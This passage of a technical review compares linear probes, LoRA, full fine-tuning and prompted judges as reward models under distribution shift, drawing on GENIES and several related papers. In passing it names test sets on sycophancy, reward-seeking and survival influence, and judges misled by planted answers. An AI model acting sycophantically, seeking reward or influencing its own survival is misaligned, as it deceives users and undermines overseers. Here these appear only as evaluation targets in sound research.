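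The sycophancy shift is better evidence for the probe. Converting the scores using the published zero-shot accuracy and target-tuned capability for this target gives accuracies of about 42% for LoRA, 74% for Mass Mean Shift and 91% for LAT. Contrastive arithmetic also reads activations from the frozen model but gets only about 29%, so leaving the weights unchanged doesn't protect a method from learning the wrong thing.

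Clymer and colleagues caution that even Mass Mean Shift does worse than chance, or about as well as chance, on six of the fifteen shifts. Judging by the table, three of these must be high-quality answers, wrong_arc and reward_seeking, where the probe scores below chance, though only slightly on reward_seeking. The other three must be Reddit comments, truthful_qa and survival_influence, where it scores at most 0.05 above chance. On wrong_arc, LoRA and the probe both score more than 0.4 below chance because they still rank true answers above false ones when the instruction is to prefer false ones.

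The methods tend to gain and lose on the same shifts, which Clymer and colleagues take as a sign that they use similar representations. Part of this pattern arises because every score subtracts the same zero-shot accuracy. Even the scores of a coin toss, which uses no representation, correlate at 0.52 with those of Mass Mean Shift.

No one seems to have published a rerun of GENIES on a newer model, although the datasets and code are public. Clymer and colleagues compared several sizes of LLaMA. They averaged accuracy on each of the 69 shifts over the methods, and these averages correlate at 0.87 between the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models and at 0.92 between the 13- and 30-billion ones. For LoRA on OpenLLaMA-3B, a smaller model that other developers trained, the correlation with LLaMA-30B is lower, at 0.74. So shifts that are hard for one LLaMA model tend to be hard for another, but these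 correlations don't show that the methods would rank in the same order on an instruction-tuned model of 2026.

### When the source matters more than the method

A method's accuracy on the same target can vary widely with the source it was trained on. LoRA scores about 42% on sycophancy_mimicry after training on the general mix and 94% after training on visual puzzles. That 52-point gap is larger than the 32-point gap between LoRA and Mass Mean Shift when both are trained on the general mix. On wrong_arc, LoRA is right on about 10% of pairs after training on the general mix and 42% after training on code. Visual puzzles aren't a better source in general, since LoRA trained on them did very badly on the questions with tempting wrong answers. A comparison of methods on one source can therefore easily reflect how well each method copes with that source.

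Hase and colleagues also compared the methods, on a shift in difficulty alone. They used Llama-2-70B to answer mostly multiple-choice questions, a task similar to a reward model picking the best of several answers. Their probe scores each answer choice using the last token's hidden states at both the middle and last layers, then picks the choice with the highest score. Because the probe had 16,384 inputs per answer and only 160 training questions, they used strong L2 regularisation. They trained LoRA on the same number of questions for about 12 steps.

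The next table compares the methods without a shift, on training and test questions of all difficulties. It gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Zero-shot | 8 or 10 examples in the prompt | Linear probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | 85.9 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| High-school and college science and mathematics (MMLU) | 48.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| Trivia that combines several facts (StrategyQA) | 62.4 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
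| The same trivia, with written reasoning | – | 72.9 | – | 75.1 |

The probe and LoRA are level on the first two sets, and the probe is 2 points ahead on the trivia. Prompting beats both with a tenth of the examples or fewer. In GENIES, by contrast, few-shot prompting barely changed the zero-shot result. The difference is probably because each example in these prompts shows a question with its correct answer, which is the task at test time, whereas the GENIES prompts showed good responses but no comparisons. LoRA is ahead when it can train on written reasoning. The probe has no result in that setting because it scores bare answer choices.

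Hase and colleagues' clearest result is that, with prompting, easy examples recovered between 72% and 100% of the gain from hard ones across six pairings of dataset and difficulty measure. Some of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 72% plus or minus 93 points for trivia questions and 97% plus or minus 59 for college-level questions. The trivia interval includes zero, so that result isn't significant at the 5% level. The school science result is much firmer, at 96% plus or minus 10 when grade level defines difficulty. Testing on questions of all difficulties narrows the intervals, to 87% plus or minus 32 for trivia and 100% plus or minus 27 for science and mathematics.

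They also used the probe to test which labels are worth buying. They fitted it on 10 to 320 questions and assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better when a tenth of the easy labels and a fifth of the hard ones were wrong. Because these experiments hold the method fixed, they support collecting reliable cooking labels over unreliable proof labels, but they don't compare probes with LoRA.

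Hase and colleagues report that the recovered share stays high across datasets for prompting and LoRA, which they call the two most effective methods. They don't make the same claim for the probe. To test whether the examples only teach the model the format of the task, they put trivially simple questions in the right format into the prompt. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone doesn't explain the results. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

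The difficulty shifts in GENIES are consistent with this. LoRA and Mass Mean Shift differ by 0.02 on the shift from easy to hard instructions and by 0.03 on the shift from easy to hard code. When only the difficulty changes, the choice between a probe and LoRA seems to matter little. The large gaps between them in GENIES appear on shifts where a cue such as length or agreement with the user favors the wrong response in the target data.

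### Linear heads and full fine-tuning on the same pairs

Neither GENIES nor Hase and colleagues tested full fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues compared it with a linear head on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text. They trained the head with the Bradley–Terry loss on the average hidden state of the response's tokens at one layer. For the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, the head has 2,048 weights.

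Most of their training pairs need no human judgment. Each of these pairs contains a human-written image caption and a copy with one detail changed. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" is paired with a version in which the fence is blue. The original counts as the better response. For comparison, they also trained on RLAIF-V, a curated collection of preference pairs. They tested on two separate benchmarks of preferences between responses about images, so both kinds of training data involve a shift.

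The table gives accuracies, in percent, for the 2-billion-parameter model after training on 15,000 pairs. The Multimodal RewardBench figures cover five of its categories, leaving out one in which length distorts the results and another on questions about images. The VL-RewardBench figures leave out the quarter of test pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | What trains | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
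|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Linear head | 55.1 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Full fine-tuning | 63.7 | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Captions with one edit | Linear head | 82.0 | 57.4 | 74.7 |

When both methods were trained on the RLAIF-V pairs and tested on the same shifts, full fine-tuning beat the linear probe by 7 points on one benchmark and 5.5 on the other. The probe had barely learned the source data, with 55% accuracy on held-out pairs, which suggests that no single direction at the layer it reads separates the responses in these pairs.

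The head trained on edited captions did about as well as full fine-tuning on curated pairs, slightly worse on one benchmark and slightly better on the other. Li and colleagues report that when both methods used edited captions, full fine-tuning caught up with the head on Multimodal RewardBench only at 8 billion parameters and above. At 32 billion, it trailed the head on VL-RewardBench, though that run stopped at step 150 of 400. So the better method depended on the training pairs. The comparison matches the number of pairs but not the amount of text, since the captions are 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V responses.

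The choice of layer also mattered. On the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head from the last layer to six layers below it raised accuracy on the five categories from 57.5% to 63.3%. That gain may overstate the effect, because Li and colleagues chose the layer using labels from the same benchmark, and they say the result can't count as evidence of transfer. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points, from 65.9% to 68.0%. On GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, it was only 0.4 points.

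They left out the safety and bias questions because scores on them depended on response length. The same recipe scored 99.8% on these questions with the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% with the 8-billion one. The smaller model's head tended to give longer responses lower scores (a correlation of −0.57), while the larger model's head tended to give them higher scores (0.44). As in GENIES, including one test that depends on length reverses the ranking. The larger model leads 65.8% to 60.2% on the five remaining categories, but the smaller one leads 70.8% to 65.9% overall when this category is included.

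Li and colleagues also fitted two heads in the same way on separate sets of edited captions, one with edits that CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, could detect and one with edits it missed. The heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% respectively on the five categories. The head trained on detectable edits was better at detecting invented details (78.4% to 72.0%), while the other was better at reasoning (63.4% to 56.8%). For a linear head, the choice of pairs mattered far more than the training settings. Picking the best of 540 combinations of settings changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points.

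A comparison under a shift should also report each method's score before the shift, as a table in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows. The paper tests reward models on judging translations into formal logic, comparing those that have a trained head with a generative verifier, which gives its verdict in the model's output. The verifier's best version has an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar data and averages 0.85 over six unfamiliar datasets. A head that scores individual steps goes from 0.76 to 0.69, and one that scores only the outcome goes from 0.76 to 0.54. The verifier scores clearly higher than both heads in both settings. But its lead over the step-scoring head shrank slightly after the shift, so these figures don't show that it transfers better than that head.

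### Probes against fine-tuned judges

A reward model can also compare two answers in a single prompt. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya and colleagues built probes for this setting and compared them with prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Their prompt shows two items, such as two summaries of an article, and asks which is more coherent. They complete it once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", each time saving the last layer's hidden state at the number. As in CCS, they subtract from each state the average state for its number. They then fit logistic regression to the difference between the two states. They also try a version without labels, which uses the direction along which these differences vary most. As with CCS, this version doesn't determine which sign means that the first item is better.

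The comparison with fine-tuning used 5,000 training examples and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The supervised probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning at all three sizes, by a wide margin on judgments of text quality and a narrower one on common-sense reasoning. Maiya and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs many more labels to match people's judgments of something as subjective as coherence, and expect it to overtake the probes when labels are plentiful.

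In GENIES, LoRA did better on familiar data by 8 points. The fine-tuned models in this study made only one pass through the data and output their verdicts as a next token, without a reward head, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Schopf and colleagues' probe for the novelty of research ideas also beat LoRA on data of the same kind as its training set. These results don't test transfer, but they do show that LoRA's advantage on familiar data isn't universal.

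In a separate transfer test with Llama-3.1-70B, Maiya and colleagues fitted probes on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. The average F1 score (an accuracy-like measure) over the 30 combinations was 0.73 for the supervised probes and 0.83 for the label-free ones. The label-free probes scored higher in 22 combinations, the same in three and 0.01 lower in five.

The supervised probes' scores clearly depended on the source dataset. Probes fitted on MCTACO, which asks how events unfold in time, averaged 0.80 on the other datasets, while those fitted on CaTeRS, which asks for the order of events in a story, averaged 0.65. The label-free probes scored almost the same on a given target whatever their source. Their directions were also very similar across datasets, while those of the supervised probes were close to perpendicular. Maiya and colleagues conclude that training on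 labels makes a probe's direction more specific to one task. For the cooking developer, this would make a label-free probe an easy extra candidate to test, though CCS, another label-free method, did little better than chance in GENIES.

In a last test, Maiya and colleagues used LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark in which some subsets contain answers designed to mislead a judge. They fitted probes on the two ordinary subsets and tested them on the misleading ones. Every method lost accuracy, but the probes lost much less than prompting on all but one subset. Smaller models showed broadly the same pattern. Neither this test nor the one across six datasets included the fine-tuned judges, so it is still unknown whether they would have lost more accuracy than the probes, as LoRA did on the length shift in GENIES, or less, as full fine-tuning did on the RLAIF-V pairs.

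## Checking whether any trained method beats zero-shot judgment

Zero-shot judgment needs no labels, so a probe or a tuned model is worth building only if it does better on the target. In GENIES this happens less often than the averages suggest. Clymer and colleagues report results on each of the fifteen shifts for five methods: LoRA, Mass Mean Shift, LAT with the plain prompt, contrastive arithmetic (CRA) and CCS. They don't report per-shift results for few-shot prompting, prompt-tuning or LAT's other prompt, any of which might have beaten zero-shot judgment on a shift where the other five methods did not.

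### Counting the shifts

The count depends on what qualifies as a win. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the row above and adds one.

| Rule | Shifts that no method wins | Newly added |
|---|---|---|
| Any differential elicitation above zero is a win | 2 | Easy → hard code; general mix → visual puzzles |
| CCS doesn't count | 3 | General mix → wrong_arc |
| Gains of 0.05 or less are ties | 5 | General mix → ranking puzzles; general mix → reward_seeking |
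| The method must also beat a coin toss by more than 0.05 | 6 | Low-quality → high-quality answers |

CCS's win on wrong_arc is doubtful, since it scores 0.38 and random choice scores 0.36. The margin of 0.05 is reasonable because gaps of 4 or 5 points between two methods can easily be noise on test sets of this size.

All these counts favor training because they use the best method on each shift, which a developer without target labels can't identify. The next table counts the fifteen shifts for each method separately.

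| Method | Gains more than 0.05 | Within 0.05 | Loses more than 0.05 | Beats both zero-shot and a coin toss by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mass Mean Shift | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| LAT, plain prompt | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| CRA | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| CCS | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

No method clearly beats both zero-shot judgment and guessing on even half of the shifts. LoRA would probably look better on an unselected set of shifts, but its gains are also modest across all the extreme shifts, where LoRA and Mass Mean Shift each average a differential elicitation of 0.07. CRA averages 0.03, few-shot prompting 0.02 and LAT 0.01, while prompt-tuning (−0.06) and CCS (−0.20) do worse than the untuned model. Random choice scores −0.24, so likelihood scoring was already well above chance on most of these shifts.

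### Why training fails to help

One possible reason is that the untuned model is already close to the best it can do, which may be true for the shift from easy to hard code. A coin toss has a differential elicitation of −0.28 there, so (0.5 − Z)/T = −0.28, or Z = 0.5 + 0.28T, where Z is the zero-shot accuracy and T is the target-tuned capability. If T is between Z and 1, Z must be between 69% and 78%. There would be nothing left to gain at the low end and 22 points at the high end. Clymer and colleagues don't report T for this target, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

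That doesn't explain the visual puzzles. The coin toss also scores −0.28 there, but LLaMA models do extremely well after training on these puzzles, so T is probably close to 1 and zero-shot accuracy, Z, close to 78%. On these estimates, LoRA trained on the general mix drops to about 61%, and the best of the five methods reaches about 71%. General instructions and exam questions contain little about completing a visual pattern. Likelihood scoring may do well because continuing a pattern is close to what a language model learns in pretraining. The ranking puzzles are similar, with zero-shot accuracy of perhaps 67% and no method more than about 5 points above it.

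True answers are better throughout the source data but worse in wrong_arc, and four of the five methods still prefer them there. Training can make this kind of failure much worse. On the questions with tempting wrong answers, LoRA trained on visual puzzles was right on 13% of pairs, compared with 37% for likelihood scoring. In other cases, training changes almost nothing. On a set that asks for unhelpful answers, LoRA trained on history questions scored 12% and likelihood scoring 14%, although a model tuned on that set reached 100%.

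The reward_seeking set doesn't fit any of these explanations neatly. When scores are converted to accuracies, all five methods fall between 49% and 51% and likelihood scoring gets 48%, while the target-tuned capability is 92%. The source pairs apparently gave the methods no useful information about whether an answer should resist a bribe.

The cooking developer's best response depends on the cause. If the untuned judge is near its ceiling, more labels are a waste of money. If the source pairs don't involve the relevant skill, labels on another subject might help. If a cue reverses, the developer needs source pairs where that cue doesn't predict the better answer, because more ordinary cooking pairs would only strengthen the model's reliance on it.

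### Beating a baseline that is below chance

Random choice beats likelihood scoring on seven of the fifteen shifts. A positive differential elicitation on those seven can be misleading, as it was on wrong_arc after training on code.

A method can beat zero-shot judgment without doing better than chance, and the shift from low-quality to high-quality answers is the clearest example. All five methods beat zero-shot judgment there, by 0.09 to 0.39, but random guessing would beat it by 0.38. LoRA, Mass Mean Shift and LAT score well below chance, and CRA and CCS are about at chance.

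A rule that reverses likelihood scoring by picking the less likely answer has an accuracy of 1 − Z, so its differential elicitation is (1 − 2Z)/T, exactly twice that of a coin toss. On this shift it would score about 0.76, far above every trained method. On the shift from short to long answers, it would be right on at least about 80% of pairs, compared with roughly 60% for Mass Mean Shift. The rule involves no learning about quality, and it would do badly on the shifts where likelihood scoring works. A developer couldn't know when to use it without target labels.

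### Why the tuned model repeats the untuned model's mistakes

LoRA and likelihood scoring tend to fail on the same shifts, and their accuracies correlate at 0.7 across the 69 shifts. The LoRA-tuned model agrees with likelihood scoring on 70% of target pairs, slightly more often than it chooses the better answer (66%), even though it was not trained to imitate likelihood scoring.

If LoRA and likelihood scoring made independent errors, they would agree less often, on 50 to 56% of pairs if likelihood scoring were right on 50 to 70% of them. Some of the extra agreement arises because certain shifts are easy for both and others hard for both. But Clymer and colleagues also found that, within most shifts, LoRA was more likely to misjudge a pair that likelihood scoring had misjudged.

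This needs explaining because a reward head starts from random weights and has no initial preference for likely text. Clymer and colleagues consider three explanations.

The paper rejects the explanation that likelihood scoring did well simply where the model was capable. If that were so, LoRA would do well there too, but target-tuned capability is close to 1 on most shifts and hardly correlates with LoRA's accuracy (r below 0.07).

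Low perplexity may also be a spurious cue. Likelihood scoring is right on most source pairs, so training might teach the model to prefer predictable text, as it can teach it to prefer long answers. If so, the better likelihood scoring does on a source, the more its mistakes should overlap with LoRA's on the target. Clymer and colleagues took the pairs that at least one method got wrong and measured the share that both got wrong. This overlap had a correlation of only 0.2 with zero-shot accuracy on the source. That counts against the explanation, but the test is not very sensitive. At least 19 of the 69 shifts use the same general mix as their source, so there are fewer distinct source accuracies than shifts.

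They also trained on sources where likelihood scoring is usually wrong, mostly by using GENIES targets as training data. A model that had learned perplexity as a cue should then prefer *unlikely* answers, making the correlation negative, but the correlation disappeared instead. This result is also inconclusive, because many of these sources are narrow. In the sycophancy sets, for example, the better answers often contain the same words, so the model could learn those words and ignore perplexity.

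Accuracy on the extreme shifts rises faster with model size for LoRA than for likelihood scoring. However, the mistakes of larger LoRA-tuned models overlap more with those of likelihood scoring, which suggests that larger models are not giving up a perplexity cue.

The remaining explanation is that training most easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone. These features also make text likely, so the tuned model would resemble likelihood scoring without using likelihood. This explanation would also fit the missing negative correlation, since a source that makes the usual features useless would push the model towards other features. Clymer and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation weak. A cleaner test would keep one subject and format, such as the cooking pairs, and select versions of the source in which likelihood scoring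 is right on 90%, 50% or 10% of the pairs.

Later work supports the idea that pretraining has lasting effects on a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traced them to differences in the log probabilities of the underlying models. The differences also appeared in new reward models trained on the same amount of data from the same source. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) concludes instead that most of the bias in the reward models it tested came from training. It attached different demographic prefixes to the same response and measured which version a model preferred. Untuned models differed in their preferences, and training made those preferences more alike. The two results are compatible if training weakens a base model's tendencies only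 where the preference data strongly favor one direction.

### The same judge before and after tuning

More recent studies compare training with prompted verdicts instead of likelihood scoring.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, made the most direct comparison of this kind. They fully fine-tuned Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, to score answers from 1 to 5. They trained it on 100,000 English examples with scores and feedback generated by GPT models, plus Spanish and Basque translations. They tested the judges on RECON, a benchmark made in much the same way as the training data, and on FLASK, which has human scores. The table shows the Pearson correlation (r) between the judges' scores and the reference scores.

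| Judge | RECON, English | FLASK, English | FLASK, Spanish | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untuned | 0.526 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Latxa 8B, tuned | 0.841 | 0.393 | 0.258 | 0.308 |
| Latxa 70B, untuned | 0.803 | 0.594 | 0.476 | 0.424 |
| Latxa 70B, tuned | 0.900 | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.336 |
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 0.844 | 0.684 | 0.577 | 0.606 |

Tuning helped both models on familiar data. On FLASK, it helped the small model but hurt the large one, and the tuned small model still did worse than the untuned large one. Elsewhere the paper reports FLASK scores for the untuned 70B model that are 0.05 to 0.07 lower, but even those are higher than the tuned model's.

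Part of the damage came from the tuned 70B model giving the top score more often after each pass through the training data. Its correlation with human scores improved a little for conciseness and readability, but fell for factuality and, more clearly, for logical correctness. This should worry a developer who wants to judge proofs, because tuning made the model worse at judging reasoning.

Fine-tuning can still make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured how often judges contradict themselves, and found that fine-tuning cut the inconsistency score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.530 to 0.245. But consistent judgments can still be wrong. The fine-tuned judge it tested, M-Prometheus, belongs to a family that did poorly on FLASK, with a correlation of 0.339 in English.

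### Trained reward models against prompted general models

The comparison changes when the prompted model is different from the trained one. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400,000 pairs from a general preference collection. They gave one version an ordinary reward head and trained another to write "A" or "B". GRAM, their own method, first trains the model to generate pairs of responses without preference labels, then trains it to give verdicts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

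| Judge | Held-out pairs of the same kind | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reward head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B, trained verdict | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B, GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | – | 64.5 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | 84.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4, prompted | – | 86.0 | 90.0 |

All three trained versions beat GPT-3.5-turbo on both unfamiliar benchmarks. The reward head trails GPT-4 by 12 to 14 points. GRAM nearly matches GPT-4 on RewardBench but trails it by almost 5 points on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The split is wider for three open 8-billion-parameter judges trained on other data, which beat GPT-4 by 3 to 4 points on RewardBench but trail it by 4 to 6 on HHH-Alignment. RewardBench results alone would therefore suggest that specialised training beats GPT-4.

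Wang and colleagues don't report how well the 8B model judges without tuning, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from training and how much from model size. Newer small models have also made zero-shot judgment harder to beat. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B averaged 90% on RewardBench when it reasoned first, without using any of the 400,000 labels, though it may have seen similar data in training.

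Creative writing is a harder test for prompted judges because reasoning can't supply a reader's taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing reward models on pairs of stories, essays and other writing. Those with a reward head averaged 52.7%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the same benchmark, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 57.5% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56.6% for o4-mini, and 53.1% and 46.8% for two models with reward heads. It also reports 59.8% for RM-R1, a trained 7-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, while *Beyond Correctness* reports 81.8% for the same judge in English. By the lower figure, RM-R1 beats the best of these prompted judges by only 2.3 points.

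Training beats zero-shot judgment more clearly when the labels come from the target itself. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on readers' preferences between stories, and both the reward heads and the generative versions significantly outperformed the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 73%. In a separate online study, people chose the story the reward model preferred 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time, while Claude's choices matched theirs no better than chance. Labels can convey taste in stories, which a general model may lack.

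Proofs are probably closer to the mathematics in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgments of long answers. On this benchmark, models with reward heads are among the best overall, but most score only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, where generative judges do better.

### What happens when a cue moves

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested trained and prompted judges on a task that resembles finding the bad step in a proof. The judge reads a log of an AI agent's actions and names the step where the agent went wrong. In one collection of 311 logs, the benchmark's makers created each failure by adding an instruction at one step and letting the agent continue. The steps after the error happened to contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 logs.

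Judges fine-tuned on these logs scored 99.7 to 100% on held-out tasks, compared with 58.8% for a prompted GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error itself. Two fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 98 and 99 points, and two of Qwen3-8B lost 36 and 31. The untuned Qwen3-8B lost 4.5 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0.

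The larger fine-tuned judges still scored about 64% and 69% after the change, above GPT-4.1's 55%, but this isn't good evidence that they had learned to check the agent's work. They may have used a second cue, the wording of the faulty steps. A simple word-based classifier that reads each step in isolation still found the error in 91% of the altered logs.

The methods Xu and Gao tested on another benchmark include a linear probe on the frozen Qwen3-8B. They trained it on 1,264 logs from other tasks and tested whether it could identify the step where a failure began. The test set contains 108 failures that researchers injected and 55 that agents made on their own.

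| Judge | Injected failures | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The probe comes first overall only because two thirds of the failures are injected. If that share fell below 63%, DeepSeek would overtake it. The injected and natural failures also differ by task, since all the coding failures are injected and most of the natural ones come from agentic tasks. Among agentic failures alone, the probe's gap between injected and natural failures shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, and the remaining gap could be chance. But a developer who planted errors in good cooking answers to get cheap labels would run the same risk of training a detector of planted errors.

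### Broader sources

A wider range of training data can reverse the result. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* compared fine-tuning and probing Llama-2-7B-Chat with asking it whether an answer was correct. The prompts for asking included a few labelled examples, so this baseline is not strictly zero-shot. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight datasets held out from training.

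| Training data | Asking the model | Fine-tuning | Logistic-regression probe | Mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 63.3 | 56.5 | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from 14 other tasks | 64.8 | 77.7 | 69.2 | 70.5 |

Every trained method did worse than zero-shot judgment when trained on data from one source but better when trained on data from 41, where fine-tuning beat it by 13 points. The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount, since probes trained on 10 examples per dataset did about as well as those trained on 800.

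The probe's advantage also depends on how accurate the model's own verdicts are. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, asking the model gave 72.7% and the mass-mean probe 73.9%, so the probe's lead shrank from nearly 6 points to about 1. The developer with a few hundred cooking pairs is in the situation shown in the TruthfulQA row, and might gain more from ten trusted pairs in each of forty other subjects than from thousands more about cooking.

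## Why a probe can transfer better than a trained reward head

Labels in forty subjects cost money, so it would help to know why a probe sometimes transfers better than a reward head trained on the same pairs. Researchers have suggested several reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Weak cue: the probe follows the same misleading cue as the reward head, but less firmly | The probe wins where the reward head is below chance and loses where it is above chance |
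| Distortion: fine-tuning damages general features that the pretrained model had | Starting from a better head, or limiting the change in the hidden states, closes the gap |
| Low capacity: a probe has too few adjustable numbers to fit the quirks of the source | Any method that trains few parameters transfers well |
| Concept direction: the pretrained model already has a direction for answer quality, and the probe reads it | Probes fitted on different subjects agree with one another and stay well above chance on new subjects |

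More than one of these can be true, and the answer may differ from shift to shift.

### Following a cue less firmly

Suppose a reward head has learned to score short answers higher. It is right on 80% of pairs when the better answer is shorter and on 20% when it is longer. A probe that relies on length half as much would be right on 65% and 35%. The probe is no better at detecting quality, but it would score higher on any benchmark where the better answer is usually the longer one.

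Clymer and colleagues published per-shift scores for GENIES that can be used to test this. A method's differential elicitation minus the score of random choice is (S − 0.5)/T, which measures how far the method is above or below chance. The table gives this value for the seven shifts where LoRA and the mass-mean probe (Mass Mean Shift) differ by more than 0.05.

| Source → target | LoRA | Mass Mean Shift |
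|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles → history | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| General mix → visual puzzles | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| General mix → truthful_qa | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| General mix → survival_influence | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Low-quality → high-quality answers | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Short answers → long answers | −0.52 | 0.11 |
| General mix → sycophancy_mimicry | −0.10 | 0.23 |

If the probe only relied less on the same cues, its figure would always lie between zero and LoRA's. It does on three of the seven shifts (truthful_qa, survival_influence and high-quality answers). On the two shifts that involve visual puzzles, the probe is further above chance than LoRA, which weaker reliance on the same cue can't produce.

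On the length shift, 0.52 of the probe's 0.63 lead is the gain from below chance up to chance. The other methods that read activations also score close to chance on this shift, between −0.07 and 0.08, so they mostly ignore length without recognising good long answers. On sycophancy, only 0.10 of the probe's 0.33 lead is that kind of gain, and the rest comes from telling better answers from worse ones.

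Across all fifteen shifts, the probe's leads over LoRA minus its deficits total 0.98. Gains from below chance up to chance contribute 0.76, gains above both chance and LoRA's score contribute 0.56, and the shifts where the probe does worse subtract 0.34. So a large part of the published lead comes from avoiding LoRA's below-chance scores rather than from beating chance. But the weak-cue explanation also predicts that the probe will do clearly worse wherever LoRA does well, and on the ten shifts where LoRA is above chance, the probe averages 0.22 to LoRA's 0.23.

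### How fine-tuning can distort features

The best-known argument for distortion comes from image classification. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked it out for a simple linear model:

1. A pretrained matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a head v turns the features into a score, v·Bx. The pretrained features are good, meaning that some head on top of them would score both source and target correctly.
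2. Fine-tuning starts from a random or zero head and changes v and B together to reduce the squared error on the source.
3. Each source example changes B in proportion to the error times vxᵀ. If a direction u is perpendicular to every source input, then xᵀu = 0, so training never changes Bu.
4. The features of source inputs therefore move, while some of the features that matter for target inputs stay where they were. The head adapts to the moved features and no longer suits the others.

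The head starts far from the value that suits the unmoved features, and v and B change in step. If the head reached that value, the source features would have moved so far that the model would get the source wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the target error that holds at every moment of training, so early stopping can't remove the problem.

Suppose each answer is described by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Cooking answers vary only in x₁, and proofs vary in both. The pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, and the true score is twice that. A probe trained on the cooking answers learns the multiplier 2, so it also scores the proofs correctly.

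Fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and can also change the weight on x₁. With very small training steps, the square of the multiplier minus the square of that weight stays at −1. Training stops when the product of the two reaches 2, with the multiplier at 1.25 and the weight at 1.6. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so x₂ now counts 1.25 times instead of twice. The tuned model makes no errors on cooking, but it misranks some proofs. A proof with the numbers (0, 1.2) should score 2.4 and one with (1, 0) should score 2, but the model gives them 1.5 and 2.

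If training starts from the probe's multiplier of 2, the error is already zero, so training changes nothing. This suggested that fitting a probe first, then using it as the starting head for fine-tuning, could fix the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on ten image shifts, such as from sketches to photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Source | Target |
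|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The probe did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the source closely. The gap varied a lot between targets, with three accounting for almost nine tenths of the total and a median of 4.5 points. Fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were poorer.

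Two checks support the proposed mechanism. When Kumar and colleagues used target labels to pick the best checkpoint and learning rate, fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe. They also found that, on one dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved source features by 0.0188 on average and target features by 0.0167, a modest difference in the predicted direction. Starting fine-tuning from the probe's head cut both movements to about 0.001.

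### Whether distortion explains the reward models

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which introduced GRM, carries this argument over to reward models. A new reward head also starts from random weights, on top of a model that learned its features from much more varied text. GRM therefore keeps the original next-word head alongside the reward head and trains both on the same hidden states, with the loss

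(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

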